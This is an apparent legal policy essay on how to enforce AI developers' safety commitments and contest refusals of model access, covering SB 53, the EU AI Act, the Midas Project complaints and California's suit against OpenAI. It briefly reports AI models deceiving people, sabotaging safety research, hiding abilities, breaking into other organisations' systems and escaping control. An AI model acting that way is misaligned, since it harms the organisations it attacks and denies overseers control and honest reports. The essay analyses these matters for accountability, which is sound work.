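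The EU's courts can then review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as confirmed in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces the Act's own explanation of its penalties. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can annul an order to withdraw a model, but they can't replace it with a milder one. The order stays in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspends it, so a company might have to keep a model off the market for months before learning that the Commission was wrong.

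A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a systemic risk, and a firm that builds products on a model can complain that the model's provider has broken the Act. Neither can force the Commission to act, because Article 93 provides only that it "may" do so. The Commission is not known to have ordered a withdrawal or fined a model provider.

Every measure in Article 93 makes a model safer or less available. Suppose a hospital in Lyon wants a model that its American developer offers only in the United States. The Commission can't order the developer to release it in France. If the developer says it is staying out of Europe because of the AI Act, the Act gives nobody the job of checking whether that is true.

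### Making companies follow their own policies

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A developer that fails to follow its framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general may sue (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

This makes a voluntary policy partly enforceable. The company still writes the policy and can change it, but must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. The penalty is also small. The law's largest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom one maximum penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The section provides only for monetary penalties, so a company could pay and keep the model on sale.

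Detecting a violation is harder than punishing one. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, written shortly before the vote, reports that legislators had just removed outside audits from the bill, so exposing a broken promise would depend almost entirely on an employee speaking up. Whistleblowers have some protection and can sue to enforce it, but they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025).

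The public sees little of what companies tell the state. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of the risk from internal use are exempt from public records requests. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the state must publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but the incident data will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn that incidents occurred without learning which companies had them.

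SB 53 could still matter in other lawsuits, because the policies it makes companies publish can serve as evidence of reasonable care, as Transformer points out. A hospital harmed by an attack could argue that the developer failed to take a precaution that all its competitors had promised.

Illinois requires the audits that California dropped. Its SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), or 7 July according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, which is close to reviewing a past decision,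 but only the attorney general can act on the result.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely resembles the California and Illinois laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as versions of one template. The shared design makes compliance easier for developers, but it also means that a rejected applicant would gain nothing by moving a complaint from California to New York or Illinois.

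Two California bills from 2025 covered AI auditors and certifiers. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the attorney general certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Neither bill is known to have become law. SB 813 might have discouraged needless caution by lowering the legal risk of a release, but neither draft gave applicants a way to contest a refusal.

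### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have had those safeguards in place before the launch.

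OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

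That reply has some force, because a legal duty to follow a rule doesn't restrain a company much if the company can decide on launch day what its own rule means. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge might do the same with a safety framework, but SB 53 contains no such rule. Still, OpenAI's reading may be what its staff intended all along. Drafts and internal messages from before the launch would help show whether it was, but the Midas Project has no power to demand them.

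The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". He could do little more than criticize it publicly, because only the attorney general can sue. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 is known to have followed.

In September the Midas Project made further accusations, which Fortune reported and the Romanian outlet Capital repeated in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project could not find these levels for the preview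 of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI again said that it complied with the law. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so its ratings may not replace those in the newer document. This accusation should be easier to settle than the first, since an investigator could ask OpenAI for the 12 ratings and check whether they existed at launch.

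### California turns to older law

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter and under older laws. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes claims for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, let them break into other organisations' systems, and misled the public about its safety. The 80 incidents that the attorney general cites are cases of lost control that OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks.

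Remedies may explain the choice of law. Under the unfair competition law, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and repay money. SB 53's penalty section offers neither remedy. The unfair competition law's fine is much lower than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation. But California's Supreme Court held in 1973 that a judge may count a separate violation for each customer misled by a false statement, so a statement that misled a million customers could in theory lead to a fine of $2.5 billion.

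The suit also covers internal testing, which a law about releases might leave out. California bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI could not blame the agents. Athrappully (2026) notes in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the nonprofits suing five AI companies rely on the same rule.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state had singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

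Attorneys general can demand evidence that a voluntary reviewer has to ask for. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) describes a joint demand by 15 states. But a subpoena may not produce answers quickly. California's attorney general said the full scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered his office's detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

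### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI has no comparable force. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes the text at length, each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangement.

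The companies therefore choose the people who check compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. One company's auditor might have full access for six months while another company's auditor might read a summary, and both companies could say they had complied. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which may make their audits more alike.

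The accord's published terms set no penalty for a breach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor found that a company's monitoring had failed, the finding would go to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. If the committee did nothing, no one could bring a claim under the accord.

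The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. If Congress codified them word for word, the law would create enforceable duties to monitor and audit models, but no duty to reconsider a refusal, because all four promises concern whether models behave as intended.

### Four ways to make a promise enforceable

A company that wants its promises to be believed can act before Congress does. Suppose Anthropic publicly promised to follow an outside panel's decisions on access to its restricted models, then ignored a ruling in favor of the programmer who maintains hospital software. Her options would depend on the legal form of the promise.

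**Contract.** If Anthropic had signed a contract with the panel, the panel could sue. The programmer could sue too, but only if the contract was meant to benefit applicants and letting them enforce it would fit its purpose. This is roughly the California Supreme Court's test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The drafters could remove the doubt with one sentence giving successful applicants the right to enforce rulings.

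Courts usually award money for a broken contract, but they may order performance when money is a poor substitute. Access to a model that nobody else sells is a good candidate for such an order, especially because the programmer could hardly estimate the monetary value of finding flaws she never found. A judge might still hesitate to order access to a powerful hacking tool. The contract could reduce this problem by making the panel's ruling an arbitration award, as ICANN's bylaws do, because a judge asked to confirm an award does not normally decide the dispute again.

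Even without a contract, she might have a claim, though a weaker one, if Anthropic had promised to give her access once she met its security requirements and she had spent $40,000 meeting them. Courts sometimes compensate people who reasonably relied on such a promise. She would probably get her $40,000 back rather than access to the model.

**A charter or an agreement with an attorney general.** Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The public can't sue to enforce that balance, but shareholders can if they together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The programmer would need to find such shareholders and persuade them that one refused application was worth a lawsuit. Even then, the law protects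 directors who made an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

OpenAI is under a further obligation because it began as a charity. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* recounts that when OpenAI wanted to restructure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that the plan was "subject to review". They allowed it in October 2025, with conditions. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying POLITICO, describes the agreement with California as binding. Under its terms, the Safety and Security Committee can halt releases, and OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

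The attorney general could presumably ask a judge to make OpenAI follow these terms, for example by stopping a release that the committee had blocked. Other people can only lobby him. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him in a letter to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Neither claim in his November lawsuit is for breach of the agreement.

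OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so needlessly refusing to release a system could arguably go against that mission. But the arrangement would be hard to copy at other companies. The attorneys general could set conditions because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure its charity, and a company that was never a charity does not need that consent.

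**The law on deceptive statements** works best when a company claims to be doing something that it isn't. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue, and in California so can a private person who lost money or property as a result. If Anthropic told customers that it always followed the panel's rulings while quietly ignoring some, an attorney general would have a strong case. The case would be much weaker if Anthropic announced that it would stop following the rulings, because the announcement would deceive nobody.

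A judge's natural remedy for a false claim is to order the company to stop making it, which wouldn't give the programmer access. Regulators can sometimes get more in a settlement. In 2012 Facebook settled federal charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and agreed to have outsiders assess its privacy practices for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that settlement. A similar settlement with an AI company could require it to maintain a review panel and follow its decisions.

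Orders based on state law may also have a limited reach. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing models without an independent third party's approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. The statute Florida cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", but OpenAI develops its models elsewhere. OpenAI had tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back.

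The White House accord might gain some legal force in the same way. If a signatory falsely told customers that an independent auditor had examined its controls, that claim could be unlawful even though the accord is not legally binding.

**Conditions on purchasing, insurance or finance.** A state that buys Claude for its offices could require Anthropic to accept the panel's rulings on applications from public hospitals. If Anthropic broke that condition, the state could end the contract or claim damages. Under similar conditions, an insurer could refuse to pay a claim and a lender could demand early repayment. The programmer could sue only if the contract gave her that right, but companies may take a large customer's threat to leave more seriously than her lawsuit.

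Federal contracts also let an insider sue on the government's behalf. The False Claims Act allows this when a supplier has knowingly lied about meeting a condition that mattered to payment. The supplier can owe three times the government's loss, and the insider keeps a share of the money recovered. An Anthropic employee who knew that the company was ignoring the panel while certifying the opposite would have a financial reason to report it.

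Insurance is less promising for the worst risks. Athrappully reports that the nonprofits' complaint cites a 10 November filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers can't set conditions on risks they won't cover, but they could still set terms for ordinary losses such as data breaches. They would mostly ask for caution, because they pay when a released model does harm but not when a hospital that was refused access to the model suffers an attack.

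### Contesting a private refusal

Apart from contract and the narrow antitrust claims available to competitors, a refused applicant's best claim is under discrimination law. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act lets people sue a business that turns them away because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. A court can order the business to stop and award at least $4,000. But only the reason for the refusal matters under the Act. If Anthropic turned the programmer away because her volunteers shared a login, the good she could have done with the model would be irrelevant to her claim.

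The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend a user, to hear the user's complaint, and to engage with an independent body if the user takes the dispute there, though the body's decision isn't binding. A developer that sells access to a model usually doesn't count as an online platform under the Act, because it doesn't publish its users' material to the public. Even if it did, these protections for suspended users wouldn't help the programmer, who never had an account.

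Employees who think their company has wrongly withheld a model have little protection either. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 protects those who report a danger to public health or safety, or a violation of the Act. An employee who told the attorney general that hospitals needed Anthropic's Model 2 would have to argue that keeping it internal endangered public health or safety, and a court might well disagree.

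SB 53 includes one measure to widen access, a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute. Regulatory Oversight describes it as a resource for researchers and others who can't afford to build frontier systems. CalCompute could help a university run a model whose weights are already public, but it would not oblige any company to share a model it has withheld.

A company could make its promise about refusals more credible by adding a procedure for access complaints to the framework that SB 53 requires. The Act requires the framework to deal with catastrophic risk, but nothing in the penalty section appears to stop a developer from adding such a procedure. If the company then ignored the procedure, the attorney general could argue that it had failed to comply with its own framework and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A judge might decide that the Act covers only the parts of a framework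 that it requires. The legislature could settle the point by requiring a complaints procedure. It could also let applicants sue, since an attorney general with 80 incidents to investigate may not have time to pursue a complaint from one hospital that was refused access.
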